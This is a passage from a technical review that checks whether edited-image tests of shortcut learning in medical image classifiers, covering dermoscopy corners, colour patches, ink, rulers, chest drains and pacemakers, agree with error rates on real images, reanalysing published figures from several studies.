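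The crude corners also show how misleading a poisoned test set can be. Each classifier was validated on images with the same kind of synthetic corner as its training images. The classifier trained with crude corners had a validation accuracy of 0.81, so its error rate on non-melanomas was at most 38%. On non-melanomas with real large corners, its error rate was 87%. Part of that difference comes from the general difficulty of the test images, since the classifier was also wrong on 64% of the non-melanomas in the "other" category. The remaining 23 points suggest that training on images with a hard-edged black surround did not enable it to handle a real surround.

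Real corners may contain detail that neither synthetic version reproduces. When Pewton and colleagues increased the contrast, they found patterns radiating from the edge into the black area that a person would not normally see in the original image. They attribute these patterns to light leaking from the dermoscope.

With three classifiers, we can also check whether removal and error counts agree across classifiers. The table uses the "other" images as the comparison group because they are nearly free of corners and come from the same test set. All figures are for non-melanomas, and a positive number means large corners are associated with more false alarms.

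| Training images | Effect of large corners by removal | Error on large corners minus error on "other" |
|---|---|---|
| No corners | 42 to 49 points | 25 points |
| Crude corners | 43 to 49 points | 23 points |
| Realistic corners | −22 to −10 points | −45 points |

The two tests show effects in the same direction for all three classifiers, and the classifier trained with realistic corners stands out in both, but the effect sizes differ. Three classifiers, apparently with one training run each, are too few to say much about ranking, especially as the first two are practically tied.

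After inpainting, every classifier makes fewer errors on the lesions that had large corners than on the "other" lesions. The lesions with large corners may be easier to recognise as harmless, or the inpainting may push scores down because it fills a large part of the image with smooth skin. The study has no sham edit that inpaints the same areas in corner-free images, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

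The conclusion about case mix also depends on the comparison group. The lesions with large corners seem harder for the first classifier than the average lesion in the validation images, but easier than the average lesion in the "other" images.

Pewton and colleagues conclude that training with synthetic corners taught the network to ignore dark corners. The removal test doesn't support this for the realistic version. If the classifier ignored corners, painting them out would change little, but inpainting large corners with the Navier-Stokes method raised sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.60 and lowered specificity from 0.80 to 0.58. The classifier now seems to treat a large corner as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Accuracy doesn't reveal this because the changes in errors on the two classes nearly cancel, leaving it at 0.60 before inpainting and 0.59 after.

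AUROC on large corners was also low, at 0.58 for the classifier trained without corners and 0.63 for the one trained with realistic corners. The rise in specificity from 0.01 to 0.80 therefore comes mostly from lower scores for all lesions, and the second classifier is only slightly better at telling melanomas from other lesions.

Heat maps, a popular third kind of evidence, would have been a poor substitute for either test. Pewton and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and measured how bright the map was inside the lesion area and in the corners. On images with large corners, the classifier trained with crude corners had the strongest focus on the lesion area, but it misclassified 87% of the non-melanomas as melanomas.

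### Colour patches on benign lesions

Nauta and colleagues removed colour patches from benign images and inserted them into malignant ones. The archive has no malignant images with patches, so only the removal test can be compared with real images.

Their published sensitivities and specificities translate into the following error rates, at a threshold of 0.4 for calling a lesion malignant.

| Images | Error rate |
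|---|---|
| Benign with a real patch | 0.1% |
| The same images with the patch painted out | 21.2% |
| Benign without a patch | 46.3% |
| Benign without a patch, after painting over a random area | 44.1% |
| Malignant without a patch | 11.4% |
| The same images with a pasted patch | 80.9% |

Benign lesions photographed with patches produce far fewer false alarms than those without, a natural gap of −46 points. Editing the patches out gives an effect of −21 points. By both measures, patches help the classifier get benign lesions right, but the natural gap is more than twice as large.

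The random inpainting is the sham edit, and it lowered the error rate by about 2 points. If it would do the same on images with patches, removing the patches alone would have left an error rate of about 23%, not 21%. The corrected effect is then −23 points, half of the natural gap. The sham is an imperfect control because the researchers ran it on a different, apparently harder group of images, and a few of the random ellipses covered part of the lesion. In some images the ellipse covered ruler marks and the malignancy score dropped, so the marks may be a second shortcut, one the researchers were not looking for.

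That leaves about half of the gap for case mix. Nauta and colleagues compared specificity on images with and without patches, saw a large difference even after inpainting, and suggested that patches may occur more often beside clearly benign lesions. So this study did make the comparison, though briefly and without calculating the two parts of the gap.

They also trained a second classifier after painting the patches out of the training images, and its results further support their explanation. Removing the patches from test images changes its error rate by only 0.6 points, but its natural gap is still −41 points, so almost the whole gap must come from something other than the visible patch.

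Inserting patches into malignant images had a much larger effect. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, and 69.5% of decisions flipped. The malignancy scores help explain the difference. Benign images with real patches scored close to zero, so most stayed below the threshold even though removing the patches raised their scores by 0.27 on average. Inserting patches changed the scores of malignant images by 0.46 on average, enough to move most of them from above the threshold to below it.

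The researchers checked whether the pasted patches lowered the scores by covering something important. They painted over the same areas with skin instead, and the scores hardly changed, so the patches themselves must have caused the drop.

The shortcut may not have caused all of the first classifier's 69.5-point drop. Pasted patches also lowered the sensitivity of the second classifier, which was trained without any, from 0.839 to 0.512. Nauta and colleagues think the patches may have been too unlike its training images. If unfamiliar combinations of patch and lesion affected the first classifier in a similar way, part of its drop would have occurred without any learned link between patches and benign lesions. The cause of the errors is therefore uncertain, as it was with the dark corners.

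To check the 69.5 points on real images, someone would have to photograph melanomas with a colour chart beside them.

### Ink photographed on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* describes a similar test with ink. Winkler and colleagues photographed the same 130 lesions before and after marking them with gentian violet, a purple dye. They also cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink. The classifier was a commercial product approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

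The reported percentages correspond to these counts.

| Photographs | Benign moles called melanoma | Melanomas missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 1 of 23 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 0 of 23 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 3 of 107 | 0 of 23 | 0.993 |

Ink added 41 false alarms, raising the false-alarm rate by 38 percentage points. This directly measures the effect of real ink on these moles, because the researchers observed both L(1) and L(0) for every lesion. Neither an edited image nor an archive of ordinary photographs can provide both.

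The classifier must have changed its answer to "melanoma" for at least 41 of the 90 moles it got right without ink. The number could be higher if ink also corrected some mistakes. The study provides very little evidence about melanomas, because the classifier missed only one without ink.

The cropped photographs allow a rare check of a removal test against the actual effect of ink. A researcher who had only the marked photographs would see cropping reduce the false alarms from 58 to 3, and would conclude that ink had caused 55 of them, or 51 percentage points. The unmarked photographs show that ink caused 41, so cropping overstates its effect by 14 false alarms, or 13 percentage points.

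The reason is that cropping removes the surrounding skin as well as the ink, along with any hair or ruler in it, and makes the lesion fill more of the picture. Evidently this helped the classifier. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would have been a good sham edit, and might have eliminated those 14 false alarms too. *Skin Deep Unlearning* quotes a general warning from Winkler and colleagues' later work that "any kind of pre-processing or segmentation itself may erroneously introduce changes" that stop a network from classifying a lesion correctly. Changes that help the classifier, as here, make the effect of ink just as hard to measure.

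Inpainting might work better than cropping because it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Someone could test this with these photographs by painting out the ink and comparing the result with the unmarked photograph of the same lesion.

Two photographs of the same lesion may differ slightly in angle, pressure or lighting as well as in ink, and these differences could change the classifier's score. Photographing lesions twice without ink would show how large this variation is. It seems unlikely to explain 41 additional false alarms, because nearly all the changes in classification would have to go in the same direction by chance.

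The larger uncertainty is whether the moles and marks in the study resemble those in ordinary practice. Clinicians probably mark mostly suspicious moles, but the 38 points are an average over all the benign moles in the study, so the effect on naturally marked moles may differ. Marks drawn for a study may also differ from those that surgeons draw before an operation.

The study does not test whether the result predicts errors on an archive. That would require running the same classifier on real images that clinicians had marked and on unmarked images with the same diagnoses. The study also cannot show why the classifier reacts to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been more common beside melanomas in the training images, but the result would be the same if purple lines merely looked like part of a melanoma.

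### Superimposed scale bars

For scale bars, Winkler and colleagues again used digital editing to superimpose six designs on images of 130 lesions. These were 107 moles and 23 melanomas, the same numbers as in the ink study, so they may well be the same lesions. The classifier was trained on more than 150,000 images this time, so the ink and scale-bar results probably come from different versions of it.

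The images in each pair differ only in the bar, whereas two separate photographs would also differ in other small ways. But the result depends on whether the classifier responds to the superimposed bar as it would to a real one. This is probably a safer assumption for scale bars than for most artifacts. Pewton and colleagues mention both measurement overlays and physical rulers among the artifacts in skin images. If a real scale bar is a graphic laid over the picture, a digital copy can be almost identical to it. A plastic ruler on the skin may be tilted, cast a shadow or press into the surrounding tissue, and a pasted flat bar would reproduce none of these effects.

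Using six designs also avoids relying on a single version of the artifact. If one manufacturer's bar caused many more errors than another's, the error rate across all real images with scale bars would depend on which dermoscopes the clinics owned, so a natural test would have to count errors separately for each design. The scale-bar study, like the ink study, measures the artifact's effect on chosen lesions and has no natural subgroup.

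### Inserted frames, rulers and red circles

Mikołajczyk and colleagues grouped real images by their content and by heat maps of what had influenced the classifier. One group consisted mostly of images with round or rectangular black frames, and another had many light-coloured lesions with rulers. This led the researchers to suspect frames and rulers, so they inserted both into other images. They did not test the classifier's accuracy on the real images in either group, so the insertion results cannot be compared with a difference in error between real images with and without the artifact.

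They also inserted red circles, which do not occur naturally in the skin-image collections they name. The table gives the average change in the classifier's score.

| Inserted artifact | Malignant lesions | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 points | 32.0 points |
| Ruler | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Red circle | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |

The red circles are a useful control because the classifier can't have learned a link between them and melanoma. Its scores still changed about as much with red circles as with rulers. This classifier's scores may therefore change by one or two points when almost anything new appears in the picture. This evidence gives little reason to think that it relied on rulers in particular, at least on average. Weng and colleagues found much larger changes with diffusion edits of rulers and a classifier trained on skewed data.

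The comparison between circles and rulers is not entirely fair, because the researchers sometimes placed circles on the lesion itself, where the circles could hide or imitate something relevant. Mikołajczyk and colleagues point out that malignant lesions can have dots and blobs that a red circle might resemble. An invented mark about the size of a ruler, placed beside the lesion, would have been a better control.

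Rulers also had a much larger effect than average in a few cases, up to 22 points for a malignant lesion. Sometimes the ruler changed the decision from malignant to benign, the opposite of what one would expect from a shortcut linking rulers to malignancy.

The effect of black frames is far too large to dismiss in this way, but it may not predict errors on real images with frames. Mikołajczyk and colleagues added the same frame to every image, with no variation in size or position, and the results of Pewton and colleagues suggest that the size of a dark surround can decide whether it has any effect. Pewton and colleagues' first classifier also reacted in the same direction even though its training data contained no frames, which makes it harder to call the reaction a learned shortcut. Mikołajczyk and colleagues' classifier may still have learned to associate frames with melanoma, because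 their data include real images with frames.

A test on real images would have needed little extra work, because the researchers had already found a group of real images with frames and the archive records their diagnoses. They could have compared the false alarms on benign lesions in that group with those on benign lesions without frames.

### The 795 images left out

*ICON decomposition* (2026) came even closer to a proper comparison. Of the 25,331 images in the ISIC 2019 dataset, 795 had a natural microscope-lens artifact. The researchers excluded these images and inserted a synthetic version of the artifact into some of the remaining ones. They trained one classifier without the artifact and nine others with it in 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the melanomas.

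Removing the natural artifact made sense because the purpose was to test a method for measuring what a network's internal layers respond to. Because the lens appeared in known amounts and only on melanomas, the researchers could be sure what each classifier could have learned.

They measured each classifier's reliance as the difference in its balanced accuracy between test images with the synthetic lens and the clean test images. Balanced accuracy is the share of each diagnosis's images classified correctly, averaged over the diagnoses. The difference grew from 0.2 points for the classifier trained with the lens in 10% of melanomas to 7.0 points for the one trained with it in 90%.

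These numbers look small because only melanoma images changed, and melanoma is one of nine diagnoses. If all nine count equally, 7.0 points of balanced accuracy correspond to 63 points of sensitivity to melanoma. Since 90% of the test melanomas had the lens, it raised sensitivity on those images by about 70 points. The same calculation gives roughly 18 points for the classifier with the lowest exposure, where only 10% of the test melanomas had the lens. Reliance per image therefore grew about fourfold, while the published measure grew 35-fold.

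The edited test images were all aligned, meaning that the lens was inserted only into images of melanomas. The experiment measures how much the lens helps a classifier recognise melanomas, but not how often it would make a classifier mistake a harmless mole for a melanoma. Measuring that would require inserting the lens into images of other diagnoses.

The 795 excluded images could have supplied the real-image half of the comparison, since none of the ten classifiers had trained on them. Running all ten on these images would have given each classifier a natural gap to compare with its insertion effect for the same kind of artifact, with the researchers controlling the strength of the shortcut.

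The classifier trained without any lens would have been particularly valuable because it had no lens shortcut to use. Its natural gap would show how much harder or easier the 795 images are for other reasons, including the unfamiliar look of the lens. Subtracting that gap from the gaps of the other nine classifiers would remove at least part of the effect of case mix. If the synthetic lens is a good substitute for the real one, the remaining gaps should be larger for classifiers with larger insertion effects.

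The images and the artifact labels are still publicly available. With all 795 images, an error rate of 30% would have a 95% interval of about ±3 points. Splitting the images by diagnosis would widen the intervals, but for any diagnosis with a few hundred images, the test could still detect an effect as large as those the synthetic lens seems to have had.

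## Chest radiographs: drains and pacemakers

The excluded lens images would have allowed a comparison across classifiers with shortcuts of different strengths. Weng and colleagues did much of that experiment with radiographs. They trained classifiers on data with weak, strong and perfect links between an artifact and a diagnosis, tested each classifier on real images and on edited copies of them, and plotted the two sets of results against each other. However, their measure on real images was not a natural gap.

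### Shortcuts of three strengths

The radiograph experiments covered pacemakers and enlarged hearts in CheXpert, and chest drains and pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14. The researchers also ran experiments on rulers and malignancy in skin images from ISIC 2018, and on smiles and age in CelebA, a collection of face photographs.

Each artifact had three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images carried it. At 50%, healthy images carried the artifact equally often, so it did not help predict the diagnosis. At 100%, healthy images presumably never carried it, so it predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The medical training sets were small, ranging from 814 images for rulers to 2,771 for drains.

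Each classifier was tested on three sets of images. The familiar set had the same link between artifact and diagnosis as the training data. The balanced set had equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of artifact and diagnosis. The flipped set was a copy of the balanced set in which a diffusion model had removed the artifact from every image that had it and added it to every image that didn't.

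To remove a drain, the program adds only 160 of the 400 noise steps that would turn the radiograph into pure noise, so most of the anatomy survives. At each step of removing the noise, it estimates what the finished image will look like, and the steering network calculates how to make that estimate look drain-free. A penalty keeps the estimate close to the original. In the second half of the process, the program also restores the original wherever the two differ only slightly, which confines the edit to a small region. The program does not use the classifier under test.

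Measuring how far a score moves doesn't require knowing the diagnosis, so this test also works on unlabelled images. Weng and colleagues count that as an advantage, but it also means that the test doesn't measure an error rate.

### Score changes and losses on real images

In the table, the drop is the AUROC on the familiar set minus the AUROC on the balanced set. Both sets contain only real images. The last column compares the balanced set with its flipped copy.

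| Artifact | Diseased training images with it | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, balanced | Drop | Mean absolute score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
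| Ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Smile | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| | 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

For each artifact, classifiers with larger score changes also have larger drops. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that their edits detect and quantify shortcut learning. However, the test is fairly easy because it compares only three classifiers per artifact, with training data ranging from no link to a perfect one. Almost any measurement that responds to the artifact should put them in the right order. Distinguishing a classifier trained at 75% from one trained at 70% would be harder, and closer to what a developer has to do.

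Judging from the table, the agreement is much worse across artifacts, though the paper does not claim this. A score change of 0.12 goes with no drop for pacemakers, while a change of 0.13 goes with a drop of 0.33 for drains. Among the medical classifiers, nine pairs have the same training percentage but different artifacts. The larger score change goes with the larger drop in four pairs and with the smaller drop in four, and one pair is tied. The edits were therefore no better than chance for deciding whether drains or pacemakers were the more urgent problem.

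Part of the problem is that editing the artifact changes the score even when the artifact was useless in training, by 0.12 for pacemakers but only 0.03 for drains. Subtracting this background change from the changes for the other two classifiers for each artifact leaves 0.24 and 0.03 for pacemakers, 0.10 and 0.04 for drains, and 0.10 and 0.01 for rulers. The order of the three artifacts then matches the order of the drops at 100% and at 75%, apart from one tie. Over all nine medical classifiers, the subtraction raises the correlation between the score change and the drop from 0.77 to 0.93.

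That improvement is somewhat overstated, because the subtraction forces three of the nine changes to zero, and the differences at 75% are barely larger than the rounding in the published figures. Still, it suggests that a score change means little unless we know how an unbiased classifier responds to the same edit. A developer can train such a classifier for comparison, but a hospital testing a finished product usually can't.

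### From an AUROC drop to subgroups

A drop in AUROC between two test sets is not a subgroup error rate. AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, and the balanced set contains four kinds of pair. Let A₁₀ be the share of correct pairs when only the diseased image carries the artifact, A₀₁ the share when only the healthy image carries it, and A₁₁ and A₀₀ the shares when both or neither do. Then

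AUROC on the balanced set = (A₁₀ + A₁₁ + A₀₀ + A₀₁) / 4

If no healthy image in the 100% classifier's familiar set carries the artifact, the AUROC on that set equals A₁₀, so A₁₀ is 0.98 for drains. The balanced AUROC of 0.65 means that the four shares add up to 2.60, which leaves 1.62 for the other three. Suppose the classifier orders pairs with equal drain status about as well as the unbiased classifier orders images in general, with an AUROC of 0.71. The two shares for those pairs then add up to 1.42, which leaves 0.20 for A₀₁.

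A healthy patient with a drain would get a higher pneumothorax score than an untreated patient with pneumothorax in about 80% of pairs. This is an estimate that assumes the familiar and balanced sets are otherwise alike, but it shows that a drop of only 0.33 can mean almost complete failure on conflicting images. The published figures don't show how many healthy patients with drains the classifier would flag at any particular threshold.

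The researchers treat AUROC only as an indicator, because other differences between the images could also cause a drop. They don't adjust for these differences, so the drop still partly reflects case mix.

### When removing a drain changes almost nothing

The most biased drain classifier reacted much less to removal than to insertion (0.04 against 0.22). The classifier trained at 75% is more concerning because its training data are closer to what hospitals produce. Removal changed its mean score by 0.01 and insertion by 0.10, while its AUROC on real images dropped by 0.14. A team that tested only drain removal, the edit Weng and colleagues consider more useful in medicine, would have passed this classifier.

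The removal may have failed. In a separate check, the researchers removed the artifact from real images that all contained it and measured how much this changed a network's confidence that the artifact was present. The mean change was 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for drains. Removal affected the most biased classifiers in the same order, at 0.40, 0.15 and 0.04. A chest drain is a long, thin tube that can cross ribs and lung, so it seems plausible that parts of it often remained. Alternatively, the network may not have been confident about the drains to begin with. The paper reports the change in confidence but not the starting level, so this can't be ruled out.

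The editing method can produce such leftovers because the steering network stops guiding the edit once it no longer detects a drain. Weng and colleagues attribute most failed edits to this. The edited image can then still contain enough of the drain to influence another classifier.

Another possibility is that the classifier had learned to use things that accompany drains. For patients without pneumothorax, the researchers used drain labels from a detector, accepting scores above 0.8 or below 0.01 and preferring the most confident cases. The images with drains may therefore come from sicker patients with other tubes and cables. A classifier trained on these images could also respond to that equipment, which would remain after the drain was painted out. The AUROC would still fall on the balanced set, because the equipment would mislead the classifier along with the drain.

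A radiologist could help separate these explanations by marking any part of a drain that remains in a sample of edited images. If removal had little effect even in images where no part of the drain remained, the classifier would probably be using something else.

### Flipping every artifact

The flipped set can be used to check the edits without more real images. In a balanced set, half the images of each diagnosis carry the artifact. If the edits were perfect, flipping every image would produce a set with the same make-up, so a classifier's AUROC should stay roughly the same, however much it relies on the artifact.

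| Artifact | 100% classifier, before and after flipping | 50% classifier, before and after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Chest drain | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Ruler | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.81 |
| Smile | 0.65, 0.73 | 0.87, 0.85 |

For the most biased ruler classifier, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79. With 508 test images, the standard error of each figure is about 0.02, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The edited ruler may be a weaker cue than the real one. If inserted rulers are fainter, or removed rulers leave traces, images with and without a ruler differ less, and the ruler distorts the classifier's ranking of lesions less.

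For the ruler classifier trained on balanced data, flipping lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.81. Editing may have destroyed a little of the detail that a classifier needs for the diagnosis. If so, the biased classifier's AUROC rose despite this damage. Case mix could also contribute, because flipping moves the rulers to a different group of lesions, where they may affect predictions differently.

The unchanged AUROC for drains does not by itself show that the edits were good, because an edit that did nothing would also leave AUROC unchanged. The scores moved by 0.13 on average, so the edits had some effect, but the AUROC check is still better at revealing faulty edits than at confirming good ones.

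### Drains in unedited radiographs

The best-known drain result uses only real images. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the classifier in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. That study labeled drains only in pneumothorax cases, so both figures were presumably calculated with the same healthy images. If so, the classifier would score a randomly chosen healthy image above a random pneumothorax image 6% of the time when the pneumothorax image has a drain, and 23% of the time when it doesn't.

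Pedersen and colleagues add that *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* found the same pattern in both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. *Beyond Distribution Shift* closely reproduced the original NIH result using drain labels from a detector, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one radiologist's labels. However, repeating the result doesn't rule out case mix as an explanation, because doctors everywhere may drain the larger lung collapses, which are easier to see.

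Olesen and colleagues found higher pneumothorax scores on real images with drains than on those without, in both men and women and in patients with and without pneumothorax. Visible severity can't fully explain this, because patients without pneumothorax have no collapse that could be larger or easier to see. Drained patients could still have other signs that raise the score, such as a recently re-expanded lung.

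Their paper describes the worst-performing groups of pneumothorax-free images as having fewer drains than average. This is the opposite of what we would expect from a drain shortcut, which should cause more false alarms in images with drains.

Olesen and colleagues' score comparison is the closest real-image counterpart to the insertion and removal tests of Weng and colleagues, because both measure scores within a diagnosis. Running drain edits on Olesen and colleagues' classifiers would show how much of the natural difference in scores disappears when the drain is removed. The training sets in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* would also suit this test. They contain real images with the same 75% share of drained pneumothorax cases as the middle classifier in the table, and people labeled the drains in one of the two datasets.

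### Erasing the disease and keeping the drain

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) took radiographs with both a pneumothorax and a drain, then edited out the pneumothorax and left the drain in place. A good classifier should call the edited image negative for pneumothorax despite the drain.

This differs from an insertion or removal test because the correct answer changes with the edit. The score should therefore change a lot, and a score that stays high is a sign of a shortcut.

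*RadEdit* follows the design of an earlier study by Rueckel and colleagues. According to *RadEdit*, that study found that drains strongly biased pneumothorax classifiers, which performed much worse on real images with a drain but no pneumothorax. Such images make up only 1% of CANDID-PTX, the collection of radiographs used in *RadEdit*, and its test set contains 16 of them.

A diffusion model trained on 487,680 radiographs edited the images using the text instruction "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest. One outline marked the pneumothorax, where the model had to make the change, and another marked the drain, which it had to leave alone. The rest of the image could change slightly to avoid a visible seam. An automatic filter then discarded edits that didn't match the instruction, leaving about 630 images.

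The drain outline was needed to keep the drain in the edited images. When the researchers used an editing method without outlines, it removed the drain along with the pneumothorax, because the diffusion model had learned that the two go together. A classifier that relied on drains would have passed a test with those images, since no drain was left to mislead it.

The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

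| Classifier | Real test images | Edited images with a drain and no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on SIIM-ACR, also to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

All the edited images are negative, so every error on them is a false alarm, and the classifier trained on CANDID-PTX had a false-alarm rate of 82%. The other classifier serves as a control, because it should have had a high false-alarm rate too if most edits had left the pneumothorax visible. Its rate was 18%, and Pérez-García and colleagues think it may retain a mild drain bias. The control is imperfect because the two classifiers differ in design as well as training data. A more direct control would be to edit the pneumothorax out of images without a drain and count how many the CANDID-PTX classifier still flagged.

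The comparison on real images would have been easy to make. The published accuracy of 93.3% is for all 1,865 test images, with no separate figure for the 16 real images that show a drain but no pneumothorax. The classifier could have been wrong on all 16 without its overall accuracy falling by even one percentage point. Sixteen images are few, but enough to detect a failure this large. If the classifier had flagged 13 of them as pneumothorax, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate would have been about 57% to 93%, far above the rate expected from a classifier that is right 93% of the time.

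The type of drain, rather than image quality, might explain why the real images gave a lower rate than the edited ones. Doctors use chest drains to remove fluid as well as air, and according to *RadEdit*, a drain for air points towards the top of the chest and a drain for fluid towards the bottom. Every edited image came from a patient with a pneumothorax, so nearly all the drains in those images should point upwards. Some of the 16 real images may show drains for fluid, which the classifier could have learned to treat differently.

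Another experiment in the paper could have provided an even better comparison between edited and real images. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive images from one source, called BIMCV, and negative images from another. Its accuracy was 99.1% on real test images from the two sources, but only 5.5% on BIMCV images with the signs of COVID-19 edited out, because it had learned to recognise the source from features such as the letters that mark left and right. BIMCV also contains real COVID-negative images, and the researchers used 1,914 of them to train and tune a better classifier. The first classifier had never seen these images, so its false-alarm rate on them would have directly checked the edited result, but the paper doesn't report it.

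*RadEdit* also includes an insertion test, in which the researchers added pacemakers to radiographs and had two programs outline the lungs. They scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, where 100 is perfect. For a program trained on 911 images of mostly healthy patients, the score fell from 97.4 to 85.0. For one trained on about 169,000 images with many abnormalities, it fell from 95.5 to 87.3. The first program tended to trace around the pacemaker as if it were the edge of the lung. The task involves no diagnosis, so a diagnostic shortcut can't explain these errors. As with the dark corners in skin images, an unfamiliar object was enough to cause them.

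The researchers warn that a drop in performance on edited images may not predict performance on real ones, because the edits may be poor.

### Inserted tags and a group rich in pacemakers

Some radiograph studies test a method on inserted artifacts before applying it to real images. *Source Matters* (2024) presents MICCAT, a classification of confounders, which are features that can become shortcuts. MICCAT separates patient confounders from environmental ones, such as objects in the image or the way a machine processes it. The paper's experiments cover four examples, including a tag placed in the upper left corner, changes in image processing such as denoising, and a variable already recorded in the original dataset.

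Researchers can insert a tag into any image, but they can vary a recorded patient characteristic only by choosing different images, so the study includes both synthetic and natural variation. It can't show whether the two give the same results, because each concerns a different confounder. Testing this would require a tag that exists in some real radiographs and that the researchers also insert into others.

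*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for finding groups of images on which a classifier does badly. The method sorts images into 15 groups using the classifier's scores and a separate network's description of each image, and nobody has to specify beforehand which artifacts matter.

To test the method, the researchers inserted bright vertical lines and a hospital tag into CheXpert radiographs. Each artifact appeared in 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. In the test images, each artifact was equally common with and without an enlarged heart. The method separated all four combinations of line and tag without any information about the artifacts. An analysis based only on the lines missed much larger differences in accuracy caused by the tag.

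They then applied the method to a classifier for enlarged hearts, using unedited images. One of the groups with the lowest accuracy contained many pacemakers.

| | Whole test set | Group with many pacemakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 76% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 77% |
| Specificity | 94% | 76% |

The classifier detects more of the enlarged hearts in this group, but its false-alarm rate is also higher, at 24% instead of 6%. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that their classifier treats a pacemaker as a sign of heart disease, which would produce this pattern.

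The evidence is weaker than it looks because the method forms the groups from the classifier's own scores. A group of high-scoring images will have high sensitivity and low specificity whatever the images contain. The group also has an unusually large share of radiographs taken with the beam entering from the back. The researchers had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, which came from Weng and colleagues.

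The classifier's balanced accuracy was 70.0% on pacemaker cases, about the same as on the whole test set (70%). It could still be using pacemakers as a shortcut, because extra false alarms and extra detections can cancel out. Retraining with more weight on the pacemaker-rich group raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases to 73.2%. With at most 200 images, that 3.2-point gain is only about as large as the standard error of either figure.

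The method found the inserted tags, so it can find strong artifacts that are unrelated to anything else in the image. This is weaker evidence that it works for pacemakers, because patients with pacemakers tend to be older and to have other heart conditions and other equipment. This study and Weng and colleagues' study both examined enlarged hearts in CheXpert and used the same pacemaker labels. Applying the pacemaker edits to this classifier would show whether pacemakers themselves raise its scores.

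### How often readers accept an edited radiograph

All the edited-image results above depend on the quality of the edits. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) independently checked one of the methods. Two readers judged radiographs edited by different methods without knowing which method had made which image. Every method received the same 240 requests to add or remove a finding, such as fluid around the lung or a pneumothorax. An edit counted as valid if it made the requested change, changed nothing else and looked free of faults.

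| Method | Requested change made | Something else changed | Valid edits | Agreement between readers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.7% | 1.7% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Simpler version of the new method | 95.8% | 2.1% | 91.7% | 0.80 |
| *RadEdit*, rerun by Afaq and Raza | 92.1% | 7.1% | 82.1% | 0.75 |

If about 18% of the edits in *RadEdit*'s drain experiment were invalid, as in the rerun, the main result would still hold. Even if the classifier had flagged all the invalid images, it would also have flagged 78% of the valid ones. The true share may have been different, because the rerun used other images and the original experiment had hand-drawn outlines of both the pneumothorax and the drain.

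The figures are less helpful for Weng and colleagues' experiments. All the requested edits concerned findings, and none involved adding or removing a drain or pacemaker. The closest result is that the new method left medical devices intact in 476 of the 480 images that contained one, which shows that it can avoid damaging a device but not that it can erase or draw one convincingly. Afaq and Raza also don't state the readers' qualifications. A reader can accept an image in which a classifier still detects traces of a drain, so a check of drain edits would need both human readers and a drain detector that wasn't used to make the edits.

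## Whether both tests pick the same corrected model

Developers who find a shortcut usually try to correct the classifier. For example, they can retrain it with a penalty for using the artifact or block part of the signal inside the network. To choose among corrections, they often paste the artifact into every test image and keep the version with the highest accuracy. This works if the same version also does best on real images that contain the artifact and loses no accuracy on clean images.

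### Suppressing a reflection inside the network

In *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues published all three scores for the same classifiers, which is rare. They trained three network designs to sort the ISIC 2019 images into eight diagnoses, and studied three natural artifacts. Band-aids tend to appear in images of ordinary moles, bright reflections in images of benign keratosis (a harmless growth), and skin markings in images of both.

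Their corrections change the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes on to the next. For each artifact, the researchers estimated a direction *v* in which the activations move when the artifact appears. If *a* stands for an image's activations and *z* for the average activations of artifact-free images, uniform suppression replaces *a* with

*a* − *v v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

When *v* has length 1, *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) is the image's distance from the average along the artifact direction, and the formula subtracts it. Every image then has the same, average amount of "reflection", including images that never had one. Clean images lose information because they also differ along that direction. Pale skin and white patches, for example, activated it strongly.

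The researchers therefore also tried suppressing the artifact only when the network predicted a diagnosis linked to the artifact, only when a detector found the artifact in the activations, or only when both were true.

The artifact in their poisoned test set is a reflection. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

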